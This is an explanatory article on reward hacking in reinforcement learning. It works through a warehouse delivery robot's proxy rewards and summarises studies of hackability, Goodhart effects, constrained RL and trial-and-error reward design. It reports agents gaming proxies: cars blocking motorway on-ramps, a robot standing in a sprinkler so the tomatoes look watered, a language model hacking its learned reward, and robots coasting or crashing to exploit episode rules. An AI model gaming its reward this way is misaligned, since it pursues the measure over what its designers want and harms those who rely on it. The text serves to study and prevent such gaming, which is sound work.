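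A designer might also want a proxy that ignores some of the true reward's distinctions between policies but keeps all its ties. Skalse and colleagues call this a simplification. One always exists for a finite set of at least two policies if no two have the same true return, but some rewards have none. Finding one requires comparing the policies' visit counts, and a designer who could list every policy and its effects would have little need for reinforcement learning.

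### Thresholds and ratios

Skalse and colleagues don't discuss threshold or ratio rewards, so applying their theorem to these is an inference, not a published result. State augmentation turns a threshold reward into an ordinary reward on a larger set of states, and the true reward is also an ordinary reward on that set. The theorem then implies that the threshold reward is hackable unless it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. For this robot, no choice of bonus or threshold produces that ranking.

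For example, a brisk robot that coasts, parking whenever it has secured the bonus by its tenth delivery, earns the bonus more often than it would by driving all day, but its true return falls from 20 to about 9.

The average of each shift's ratio can be treated in the same way, as a reward given at the end of the shift. The ratio of average goals to average collisions isn't linear in the visit counts, but the wedge argument needs only small changes, and for those the ratio acts as a linear penalty on collisions equal to its current value. At the brisk policy that penalty is 10, twice the true one. Replacing one brisk shift in ten with a timid one raises the ratio from 10 to 10.03 but lowers the true return from 20 to 18.15. The ratio and the true return move in the same direction under every small change only where the ratio is 5, as it is for the reckless policy.

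### What ordinary rewards can't express

The theorem leaves the designer one useful option: finding a reward that ranks policies correctly. For some objectives, no ordinary reward does. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks can't be captured by any reward that depends only on the current state, action and next state. This holds whether the designer describes the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of possible episodes.

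In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any direction will do. If the state is only the agent's position, no reward makes these four policies better than all the others. Another example has two states and two actions, left and right, and the agent should take each action in exactly one state. The difficulty is easiest to see if the actions don't affect which states the agent visits. The acceptable policies are left-right and right-left, and the unacceptable ones are left-left and right-right. Each pair contains every action once in every state, so the two pairs have the same total return. If both acceptable policies have the highest possible return, both unacceptable ones must too.

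These failures also occur in randomly generated examples. Abel and colleagues sampled sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete model of the environment. Even when two environments each have a suitable reward, there may be no single reward that works in both.

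State augmentation solves some of these problems. If the agent's state includes its first direction, a reward can depend on whether it keeps to that direction. But augmentation doesn't help when the objective depends on averages across episodes. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers objectives that combine several expected returns, such as average goals and average collisions. It proves that a single ordinary reward can rank policies the same way as such an objective only if the objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of those returns.

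As a result, two objectives that resemble the warehouse designer's options have no equivalent ordinary reward: counting how many expected returns reach set thresholds, and maximising one expected return subject to a minimum for another. There are exceptions in special cases, such as when every policy meets the condition. Augmentation can handle a bonus in each episode, but a threshold on average performance is a different kind of objective.

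The ratio of averages fails for the same reason. A brisk robot that works half of its shifts averages 20 goals and 2 collisions, so its ratio is 10, the same as a full-time brisk robot's. A linear penalty gives the two equal scores only if it is 10 per collision. Half-time and full-time timid robots both have a ratio of 20, and their scores are equal only if the penalty is 20, so no single penalty produces both ties. Dinkelbach's method still finds the policy with the best ratio, because it doesn't need to rank the other policies correctly.

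Skalse and Abate insist on the whole ranking of policies because learning algorithms rarely find the best one in a complex environment. For any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, there is always a reward that makes it the best. But a designer who already knows that policy doesn't need to train an agent to find it.

### How training on a proxy goes wrong

The unhackability theorem proves that harmful changes exist, but not whether training will make them or how much damage they would do. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) addresses these questions. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In reinforcement learning, it predicts that as training increases the proxy return, the true return will rise at first and then fall.

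Their explanation is geometric. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and its corners are deterministic policies. Training on the proxy moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is less than 90 degrees, the true return also rises at first. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it can't continue in the same direction, so it moves along the side in a direction that still raises the proxy return. That new direction may lower the true return, and the same can happen at each later side the policy reaches.

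The delivery robot shows the effect if its only two coordinates are goals and collisions and it can mix its four policies. Suppose the true penalty is still 5 per collision but the designer uses 2. The robot starts at the parked policy and moves along the edge of the shape to timid, then brisk, then reckless.

| Stage of training | Change in proxy return | Change in true return | Distance moved | Proxy gain per unit of distance |
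|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked to timid | +1.8 | +1.5 | 2.0 | 0.90 |
| Timid to brisk | +30.2 | +18.5 | 38.2 | 0.79 |
| Brisk to reckless | +4.0 | −20.0 | 21.5 | 0.19 |

The last stage adds little to the proxy return and removes all the true return gained before it. The falling numbers in the last column are typical. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path of steepest ascent. When this gain is small, the robot's policy is moving almost at right angles to the proxy, so the return from a true reward that differs only slightly from the proxy may be falling.

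This gives them a rule for when to stop. The designer needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below

sin(θ) × the length of the proxy reward's vector

The vector here is (1, −2), for goals and collisions, with length √5, or about 2.24. The true reward's vector is (1, −5), which is about 15 degrees away. The limit on the gain is therefore about 0.59, and training stops at brisk, as the designer would want.

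The result depends heavily on the designer's estimate of the angle. With a θ of 25 degrees, the limit is 0.94 and the robot never leaves its parking space, while with a θ of 4 degrees, the limit is 0.16 and the robot becomes reckless. The designer would have to estimate the angle without knowing the true penalty. Karwowski and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on how a learned reward was trained, or on expert judgements of the true reward.

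Researchers measured how often the true return falls as a proxy is optimised more strongly. They generated random environments, including grids, trees and networks of states with random transitions, and paired each true reward with a series of proxies increasingly far from it. The true return fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which produced 30,400 data points. The rewards were random and any fall counted, however small, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often designers' rewards fail.

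The stopping rule prevented every fall in these experiments, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training once any true reward within the angle θ could fall, even though most of those rewards would have kept rising if training had continued. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it mainly for tasks where avoiding a fall is essential.

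*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes a similar effect in language models trained on human preferences. It treats the learned reward as a weighted average of how likely people are to accept an answer and a spurious feature that people happened to favour in the training data. Stronger optimisation amplifies both. In one simple example, training lowers the true rate of acceptance even though the reward looked predictive beforehand.

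For instance, suppose a model gives two answers equally often. People accept one 80% of the time and the other 50%, so average acceptance is 65%. The worse answer sounds more confident, and its learned reward is 0.2 higher. A standard training method multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/λ), where a smaller λ means stronger optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Average acceptance drops only to about 64% with λ = 1, but to about 54% with λ = 0.1.

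### More capable agents

A better agent can also optimise more strongly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in 2022 by writing flawed proxy rewards for several simulated environments. According to Skalse and colleagues, training on the proxy led to reward hacking in five of the study's nine settings.

Three of the environments simulated road traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment for diabetes. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reused them and explains how the true and proxy rewards differed. In its version of the traffic task, the true reward is based on total commuting time and the proxy on average speed. The pandemic proxy left out the political damage from some decisions, and the diabetes proxy prioritized saving money on insulin over the patient's health.

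Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the model, how finely it could control its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained. More capable agents often had a higher proxy return and a lower true return. In some cases, the true return dropped sharply once capability passed a certain point.

The delivery robot suggests how a small improvement could have such a large effect. With a penalty of 2 per collision, the brisk policy earns 32 on the proxy and the reckless policy earns 36. A robot with poor control at high speed may never manage the reckless policy's 60 deliveries, so it stays with the brisk policy and has a true return of 20. If a better controller makes those deliveries possible, the robot gains 4 on the proxy by switching, and its true return drops to 0. Tests on the weaker robot would not have revealed this problem.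 The larger navigation network in *OVRL-v2* likewise began to loop only well into its training.

### Proxies that start out reasonable

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the definition of unhackability is too strict to be useful, because it excludes every proxy that doesn't match the true reward's ranking. Defining reward hacking as any fall in the true return would be too broad. Training an agent on the exact opposite of the true reward would lower the true return, but few people would call this reward hacking, because the reward was never a sensible proxy.

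One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when an agent trained on this proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy. For example, when people drive normally, higher average speeds correlate with shorter commutes. But cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, which kept traffic on it fast and left other drivers waiting indefinitely.

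Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments: the three simulators, a language model trained on human preferences, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy gives it extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In every environment, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on it lowered the true return. The table gives median true returns over five training runs, and higher is better.

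| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The language model's "true" reward was a larger learned reward model, which an agent was found to be able to hack too, with enough optimisation. Most of the environments came from earlier work on reward hacking, so the table shows how severe reward hacking can be, not how common it is.

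A strong correlation between the proxy and true rewards offers little protection against hacking by itself. Suppose the warehouse designer sets a penalty of 15 per collision when the true penalty is 5. Over a long shift under the brisk policy, the two rewards have a step-by-step correlation of about 0.94, because both are positive at deliveries, negative at collisions and zero otherwise. But the timid policy earns the highest proxy return of the four, and its true return is only 1.5. Choosing it counts as hacking if the robot replaces a brisk human driver, whose true return is 20, but not if it replaces a driver who made the same few careful trips, even though the robot behaves identically in both cases. The definition is therefore most useful when there is an existing policy that people would otherwise keep using.

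The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is reliable only near the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true return that weakens as the agent's visit counts move away from the base policy's, which supports training the agent to stay close to the base policy.

### Hackable does not mean hacked

Skalse and colleagues note that their theorem concerns hackability, which is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they consider their definition of it arguably too strict. The definition treats the true and proxy rewards symmetrically, so it counts policies with a high true return and a low proxy return, many of which training would never find. For example, a dishwashing robot would earn an enormous true return by solving climate change, but it is very unlikely to discover how while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that future definitions could ignore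 small losses, or weight each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it.

They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating it before deployment. They say that to prevent hacking, designers have to restrict the available policies, limit how strongly training optimises the proxy, or give up on maximising a reward.

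A designer mainly needs to know whether the policies that training is likely to reach are good enough. Of the delivery robot's four policies, the brisk one has the highest return for any penalty between 2.5 and about 9.7 per collision. Every wrong penalty in that range is hackable in theory, but a robot that finds the highest-return policy of the four will still do what the designer wants.

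## How should a reward trade goals against collisions?

With a linear penalty, the price of a collision determines which of the delivery robot's four policies earns the most.

| Price per collision | Parked | Timid | Brisk | Reckless | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 36 | 48 | Reckless |
| 3 | 0 | 1.7 | 28 | 24 | Brisk |
| 15 | 0 | 0.5 | −20 | −120 | Timid |
| 30 | 0 | −1 | −80 | −300 | Parked |

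Driving recklessly instead of briskly adds 20 deliveries and 8 collisions, so it raises the total reward only if the penalty per collision is less than 20 / 8 = 2.5 deliveries. Driving briskly instead of timidly adds 38 deliveries and 3.9 collisions, so it raises the total reward at any penalty up to about 9.7. A designer who decides that 20 more deliveries aren't worth eight more collisions, but that 38 more are worth about four, can therefore set any penalty between 2.5 and 9.7 and get the right policy without knowing exactly how bad a collision is.

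The range is this wide partly because the robot has only four policies. A real robot can drive at any speed, so a slightly wrong collision penalty would make it drive slightly too fast or too slowly.

The threshold and the ratio also set rates at which the robot trades goals against collisions, 10 and 20, but these are harder to see. With a linear penalty, the rate is a number in the code that anyone can read and dispute.

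### The economists' case for linear pay

Under a linear penalty, a collision reduces the robot's reward by the same amount whether the episode began well or badly. Holmström and Milgrom (1987) made a similar argument about pay in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*. They modelled a worker who can see results come in and adjust their effort in response. A bonus for reaching a target encourages such a worker to ease off when ahead and to give up when far behind. In their model, the best contract pays a fixed amount plus a constant share of the results.

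Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, applied the idea to company budgets. Managers who get a bonus for meeting a target have a reason to negotiate an easy target and to move sales or costs from one year to another. He recommended that pay rise in a straight line with performance, with no jump at the target.

Holmström and Milgrom's result gives only limited support for linear rewards. It depends on specific assumptions about the worker's attitude to risk and what the worker can control, and a robot trained to maximise expected return doesn't match that worker. A linear reward can also have the wrong slope, and it doesn't correct bad measurements, as the Roomba without rear bumpers showed.

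A linear reward can also treat two different results as equal. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that earns reward in proportion to its progress along a route. A car that always stops halfway earns the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. The researchers would much rather use the second car. The delivery robot's reward avoids this problem because it gives nothing for carrying a parcel halfway.

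### The break-even check

With a penalty of 10 per collision, the brisk robot earns 40 − 10 × 4 = 0, the same as the parked one. With any lower penalty, it earns more than the parked robot, even though it has one collision per ten deliveries. In general, with a penalty of p per collision, driving earns more than parking as long as the robot makes more than p deliveries per collision.

The designer can use this to check a collision penalty before training. With a penalty of 3, the robot would earn more reward by driving than by parking, even if it hit something once every four deliveries. If the designer would switch off a robot that drove like that, the penalty is too low.

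The check can also show that the robot isn't good enough. Suppose the warehouse allows at most one collision per 100 deliveries. The collision penalty then has to be at least 100, and at that penalty the best of the four policies is to park. Lowering the penalty would get the robot moving, but only by rewarding a crash rate above the warehouse's limit.

Knox and colleagues applied this kind of check to self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely, usually with help from the researchers who wrote them. They compared a successful trip, a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and a car that stays parked.

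Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. In one, the car earned 1 point for each metre of progress along a route of about a kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimated that a car that crashed halfway earned about 501 points and a parked car earned 0. Totally wrecking the car subtracted about 2 points, equal to the reward for two metres of progress, and nearly all of that penalty was for leaving the lane.

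For the two rewards that preferred parking to a certain crash, the researchers calculated how often the car could crash before parking became the better choice. One was for crossing an intersection:

| Outcome | Return |
|---|---|
| Successful trip | 0.8 |
| Parked until time runs out | −1 |
| Crash halfway | −10.1 |

If a share q of trips succeed, driving earns an average reward of 0.8q − 10.1(1 − q). This equals −1 when q is about 0.835, so driving is the better choice under this reward even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. Each trip is about 20 metres long, so that crash rate means one collision every 0.11 km.

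The other reward breaks even at one collision every 1.02 km. (The appendix lists the crash's return as −515.71, but its formula gives −2,342, and the 1.02 km follows from that value.) Even under this reward, the strictest of the nine, a car would still be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers estimate drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do in the US.

These figures rely on rough assumptions about speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where crashes hurt nobody. The papers date from 2017 to 2020, so newer rewards may do better. But the gap is so large that different assumptions would hardly matter.

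A practical reason to set the penalty low is that an untrained car crashes constantly. With a realistic penalty, it may learn to stay parked and never learn to drive. If the delivery robot starts out with two collisions per delivery, a penalty of 5 per collision gives it 1 − 2 × 5 = −9 for each delivery, so it would also do much better by staying parked.

Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The robot's penalty could start at 0.3, where even its clumsy early attempts earn 0.4 per delivery, and rise to 5. The low penalty is then a temporary shaping reward, and the robot finishes training on the reward the designer wants.

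### Eight sanity checks

The comparisons with a parked car are two of eight checks Knox and colleagues recommend for any reward function. Failing any of the first four checks in the table means the reward is flawed, while failing any of the others is a warning sign.

| Check | What they found in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include unsafe shaping? | 13 of 19 clearly used shaping rewards, such as a penalty for changing lanes |
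| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Does it accept too much risk? | The other 2 accepted a collision every 0.11 km or 1.02 km |
| Do trained agents exploit a loophole? | No blatant cases, but one car stuck to the middle of a racetrack when other lines were faster |
| Is anything important missing? | Passenger comfort is an example of something a reward may leave out |
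| Does it count anything twice? | Penalising both collisions and repair costs would count some damage twice |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 papers whose researchers described the process |
| Is the description complete? | Only 1 of 10 papers fully described its task |

None of the eight closely studied papers with shaping rewards separated those rewards from the true reward or discussed whether they were safe, although potential-based shaping had been available since 1999.

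Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing everything in money, so that the parts of the reward can be added together. Suppose each delivery earns the warehouse $4 and the average collision does $20 of damage. The penalty for a collision should then equal the reward for five deliveries. If one collision in a million kills someone, the designer can also include the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value for preventing a death, $11.6 million, which adds $11.60 per collision. That raises the cost of a collision to $31.60 and the penalty to 7.9 deliveries. People can reasonably object to these numbers, and stating them makes it possible to object to something specific.

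### Setting a limit instead

Sometimes the designer has to meet a fixed limit on collisions and can't choose the penalty for each one. For example, an insurer might allow an average of five collisions per shift, and the warehouse wants as many deliveries as possible within that limit. This is a constrained Markov decision process, with the constraint on the average number of collisions per shift.

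The usual way to train an agent on such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price and adjusts it during training. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it works. With a limit of d collisions and a price of λ, the objective is

expected goals − λ × (expected collisions − d)

The algorithm repeats three steps:

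1. Train the agent for a while on goals minus λ times collisions.
2. Measure how many collisions it now has on average.
3. Raise λ if the average is above d, and lower it if the average is below d, but never below zero.

With a limit of five collisions per shift on average, the delivery robot's best plan is to drive recklessly on one shift in eight, chosen at random, and briskly on the other seven. It then averages 40 + 20 / 8 = 42.5 deliveries and 4 + 8 / 8 = 5 collisions. A limit is also a kind of threshold, because the robot gains deliveries by using up the one collision per shift that brisk driving leaves unused.

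The table shows the best plan for each of several limits. The last column gives each plan's value to a designer who thinks a collision is as bad as losing five deliveries.

| Limit on average collisions | Best plan | Deliveries | Price implied by the limit | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Always reckless | 60 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 |
| 5 | Reckless one shift in eight, otherwise brisk | 42.5 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
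| 4 | Always brisk | 40 | 2.5 to 9.7 | 20 |
| 3 | Brisk about three shifts in four, otherwise timid | 30.3 | 9.7 | 15.3 |

As with Dinkelbach's method for ratios, the weight on each collision depends on the policies available to the robot, not on the harm a collision does. That is fine if the limit itself is what matters. If the designer picked five because it sounds reasonable, a linear penalty is a better way to specify how many goals to give up to avoid a collision.

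*Position* (2025), a paper that recommends constraints for deep learning, similarly argues that fixed penalties are often the wrong starting point when a requirement is non-negotiable. It doesn't claim that every learning problem needs a constraint.

### Why the price swings

The robot's mixture of brisk and reckless shifts is not unusual. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no randomness. Roy and colleagues point out that under a constraint, the agent may need to choose some of its actions at random.

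This makes the Lagrangian method awkward to use. At a penalty of exactly 2.5 per collision, brisk and reckless both score 30. At a slightly higher penalty, brisk scores better and has fewer collisions than the limit allows, so the method lowers the penalty. At a slightly lower one, reckless scores better and far exceeds the limit, so the method raises the penalty.

Suppose the price rises by 0.1 for each collision above the limit and falls by 0.1 for each collision below it, and the robot switches immediately to whichever policy earns more, staying brisk in a tie. A reckless round at a price of 2.4 raises the price to 3.1. Seven brisk rounds then bring it back to 2.4, and the cycle repeats. The robot is reckless in one round out of eight, as the best plan requires. But if training stops during the reckless round, the designer gets a robot that always drives recklessly and averages 12 collisions.

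Real algorithms change the policy gradually, but they also oscillate. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports that the quantity being limited and the penalty weight both oscillated throughout training, and that agents often broke the limit. To counter this, it uses a controller from engineering that also responds to how fast the limited quantity is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports a further reduction in oscillation with a more elaborate controller, though only in simulation. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), which studies walking robots, mentions that agents may also break limits during training because the penalty weight takes time to catch up with their behaviour.

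A designer could instead penalise only collisions above the limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, generally enforces the limit exactly only if the penalty is infinitely large. For the delivery robot, each extra collision near the limit of five brings 2.5 more deliveries. If the penalty is the square of the excess, the robot goes 1.25 collisions over the limit, the point at which the penalty starts to rise by more than 2.5 per collision. Multiplying the penalty by ten reduces the excess to 0.125, but no finite multiple reduces it to zero. A penalty proportional to the excess does enforce the limit at any rate above 2.5, but the designer has to know that number. *CSPO* warns that large penalties can also make training noisier and agents too cautious.

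### Stricter limits

A limit on the average number of collisions still allows individual shifts to exceed it. If collisions happen at random at a constant rate, about 21% of brisk shifts have more than five collisions, although the average is four. With the mixture that averages exactly five, the limit, 31% of shifts have more than five.

The designer can limit how often this happens. If at most 5% of shifts may have more than five collisions, the robot can't always drive briskly. The designer can also limit the average number of collisions over the worst shifts. The brisk robot averages about 7.8 collisions in the worst tenth of its shifts, so it would also fail a limit of five on that average.

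The strictest version applies the limit to every shift. The robot then needs to know how many collisions it has had so far, so the count must be added to its state (state augmentation). If it drives briskly and parks after its fifth collision, it makes about 36 deliveries on average and never exceeds the limit. But like a threshold reward, this limit lets the robot become careless near the end of a shift with few collisions.

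*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Jiang and colleagues for limits of this kind. The agent receives no penalty until it exceeds the limit, and then it is penalized at once for everything that counted toward the limit. With a limit of five collisions, the first five would bring no penalty and the sixth would bring the penalty for all six. The paper notes that this sudden jump is hard to capture in the agent's value estimates.

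Ending the episode when the agent breaks a rule can give the agent a reason to break it. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) examines a method that cuts an agent's reward when it violates a constraint, as if the episode might have ended there. This also shrinks penalties, so an agent penalised for things like energy use can gain by violating the constraint. Similarly, if the delivery robot loses points for every minute of its shift and a collision ends the shift, a robot that can't earn more than it loses gets its best score by crashing as soon as possible. The paper solves this by making every reward zero or positive, for example by rewarding low energy use instead of penalising high use.

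### How well limits work in practice

Roy and colleagues, working at the video game company Ubisoft, give the clearest comparison between penalty weights set by hand and penalty weights learned from limits. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while meeting up to three requirements: look at a marker at least 90% of the time, stay out of lava 99% of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time.

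They first tried fixed penalties. Each requirement had seven possible penalty sizes, from one tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and they tested every combination.

| Requirements | Combinations tried | Combinations that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

They then switched to limits on the share of time the agent could spend doing something. A limit of 1% of the time in lava is much easier to choose than a penalty for each step in lava. With one requirement at a time, the Lagrangian method worked well. With five, the agent, like the parked robot, found an easy way to meet every limit but failed to reach the goal at all.

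An agent that also reached the goal would have earned more, so the objective wasn't wrong here. The agent was stuck because any improvement would have meant temporarily breaking some of the limits. Roy and colleagues solved this by also requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. The agent then learned to meet all the requirements. The method also worked in a much larger game world, with four requirements and up to 50 million training steps.

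The comparison isn't completely even, because the agents with fixed penalties trained for 3 million steps and those with five limits for 10 million. A good combination of penalties may also exist outside the 343 tested, which covered only seven values per penalty. But a designer looking for one would face the same difficulty, and would have to train an agent for every failed attempt.

Limits can fail badly if they are impossible to meet. When Roy and colleagues required the agent never to touch the ground, the penalty weight kept rising until training collapsed. They prevented the collapse by making the penalty weights shares of a fixed total.

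Other comparisons also tend to favour learned penalty weights. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), a learned weight led to fewer and smaller violations than any of the fixed weights tested. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark that compares safe learning methods on several simulated robots, found that Lagrangian methods, which learn the weight, were generally the best at avoiding harm, though their task performance was mediocre for robots with legs. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed weights between 0.3 and 1,000, with a limit on how much a weight could reduce the agent's return. In a task with a simulated car, no weight met the limit, so the researchers used 0.3, which came closest.

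These studies evaluate agents mainly by whether they meet the limits, which doesn't show that the limits were right. A learned penalty weight can't correct a limit that the designer has set too high.

### If the ratio has to stay

Sometimes a manager or regulator insists on a ratio. Knox and colleagues mention that California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is any time the car leaves autonomous mode or a safety driver takes over. This figure ignores how difficult the roads were. It also rises when safety drivers intervene less often, which may lead to more collisions. The researchers suggest reading it together with miles per collision, because intervening less often pushes the two in opposite directions.

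The best safeguard is to report the ratio but train on a different reward. If the ratio has to be the reward, three rules make it safer.

The first fix is to require a minimum amount of work. If a shift with fewer than 40 deliveries earns nothing, the timid policy earns no reward, and the brisk policy has the best ratio of those left. But the robot gains nothing by exceeding the minimum unless the additional trips are unusually safe. The designer should therefore set the minimum at the number of deliveries the warehouse wants rather than the lowest number it could tolerate.

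The designer also needs an explicit rule for shifts without collisions. One option is to count them as having one collision. Brisk then earns an average of 13.7 per shift, reckless 5.5 and timid 2.0, but the first collision in each shift does not lower the reward.

Finally, the designer can divide total deliveries by total collisions over many shifts. This removes the advantage of erratic driving and makes a zero denominator much less likely. A single timid shift has a 90% chance of no collisions, while the chance of no collisions across 100 timid shifts is about 1 in 22,000. The designer has to fix the number of shifts in advance so that the robot can't stop while its ratio is high. The minimum is still necessary, because the timid policy has the best ratio even when shifts are pooled.

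With all three rules, the ratio picks the brisk policy. So does a linear penalty of 5, which needs only one number.

### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Designers often choose a collision penalty by training an agent, watching what it does, and adjusting the reward until it behaves well. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that 22 of the 24 experts they surveyed had designed their latest reward function this way.

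They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, design a reward for a simple game. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. Its goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The participants chose four rewards, one each for being both hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

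Most participants (53%) submitted a reward that was wrong for at least one layout of the game, so even a perfect agent would not do what they wanted. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were right, but with them in opposite corners, only 47% were. A reward that works in an easy version of a task can therefore fail in a harder one.

The main cause was that participants rated how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up over time. One participant gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. An agent can collect 0.3 at nearly every step by staying at the water and drinking, while a trip to the food risks thirst and its penalties, so the best policy under this reward is to keep drinking and never eat.

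Participants also tended to fit the reward to the learning algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition of overfitting is generous, since one better result among several rewards and three algorithms is enough to meet it. But a separate experiment supports the finding. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions with the same algorithm and two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, and the two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1).

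Both experiments used only this one game, so the percentages may not apply to robots or language models. But the same habit could cause harm in the warehouse. Suppose a weak learning algorithm leaves the delivery robot parked when the collision penalty is 5, so the designer lowers the penalty to 2 and the robot starts driving. The reward seems to work until someone installs an algorithm good enough to learn the reckless policy.

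Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for shaping rewards, which only help the agent learn. They recommend changing the true reward only if watching the agent changes the designer's mind about what the task is.

### A checklist

- **Compare a crash with staying parked.** Seven of the nine driving rewards that Knox and colleagues tested preferred the crash.
- **Work out the worst crash rate the reward would accept.** The strictest of those nine accepted one collision every 1.02 km.
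- **Use a limit when someone has already fixed the limit, and a price otherwise.** With an average limit of five, the delivery robot uses up its spare collisions by driving recklessly.
- **Test the finished agent against the limit.** Costs swung above and below the limit during training in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.
- **Check that the agent still does the task.** The agent that Roy and colleagues trained with five limits met them all and never reached its goal.
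- **Add up the reward over a whole episode, including in the hardest version of the task.** Only 47% of the rewards that Booth and colleagues collected were right in the hardest layout.
- **Check the reward again after changing the learning algorithm or its settings.** Changing only the discount factor reshuffled their ranking of 5,196 rewards almost completely.
- **If the reward must be a ratio, add a minimum workload, a rule for zero and a fixed number of pooled episodes.** The support for this is the robot's arithmetic, not an experiment.

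## How well do methods for finding and correcting gaming work?

A reward can pass every check before training and still contain a loophole, so designers also need ways to spot gaming once training starts and to limit the damage. Each method below depends on something the designer may not have, such as an independent count of collisions or an existing policy that works fairly well.

### Counting deliveries and collisions separately

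The method that takes the least effort is to measure what the designer cares about separately from the reward and check those measurements throughout training. If the reward keeps rising while the measurements level off or fall, the agent may be gaming the reward.

Suppose the warehouse starts with a brisk robot and trains it further. The table shows what the designer would see as the robot learned four of the earlier exploits. The coasting robot parks if it has secured the bonus by its tenth delivery. Otherwise, it keeps driving.

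| Exploit | Change in reward | Deliveries counted | Collisions counted | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making only the safest trips | Ratio rises from 10 to 20 | 40 to 2 | 4 to 0.1 | The delivery count |
| Coasting | Chance of the bonus rises from 63% to 83% | 40 to 18 | 4 to 1.8 | The delivery count |
| Moving parcels between neighbouring shelves | Ratio rises from 10 to 100 | Stays at 40 | 4 to 0.4 | Parcels reaching the loading bay |
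| Bumping into things where the sensor misses half the bumps | Ratio rises from 10 to 20 | Stays at 40 | 4 to 2 | Damage found at inspections |

Raw counts are enough to catch a robot that skips trips or coasts. The other two exploits look like progress in those counts, because the log and the reward rely on the same faulty measurement. To catch those, the designer needs a count from a separate source, such as the loading bay's records.

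Averages can also hide gaming that happens only in certain situations. Suppose that in one shift in ten, the robot is one delivery short of the bonus before its last trip and takes the risky shortcut, which has a 40% chance of a collision. This adds only 0.04 collisions to an average of 4 per shift, and the designer would need roughly 10,000 shifts to tell that increase from chance. If the designer instead groups the last trips in the log by how far the robot is from the bonus, the pattern is obvious after a few dozen trips that start one delivery short.

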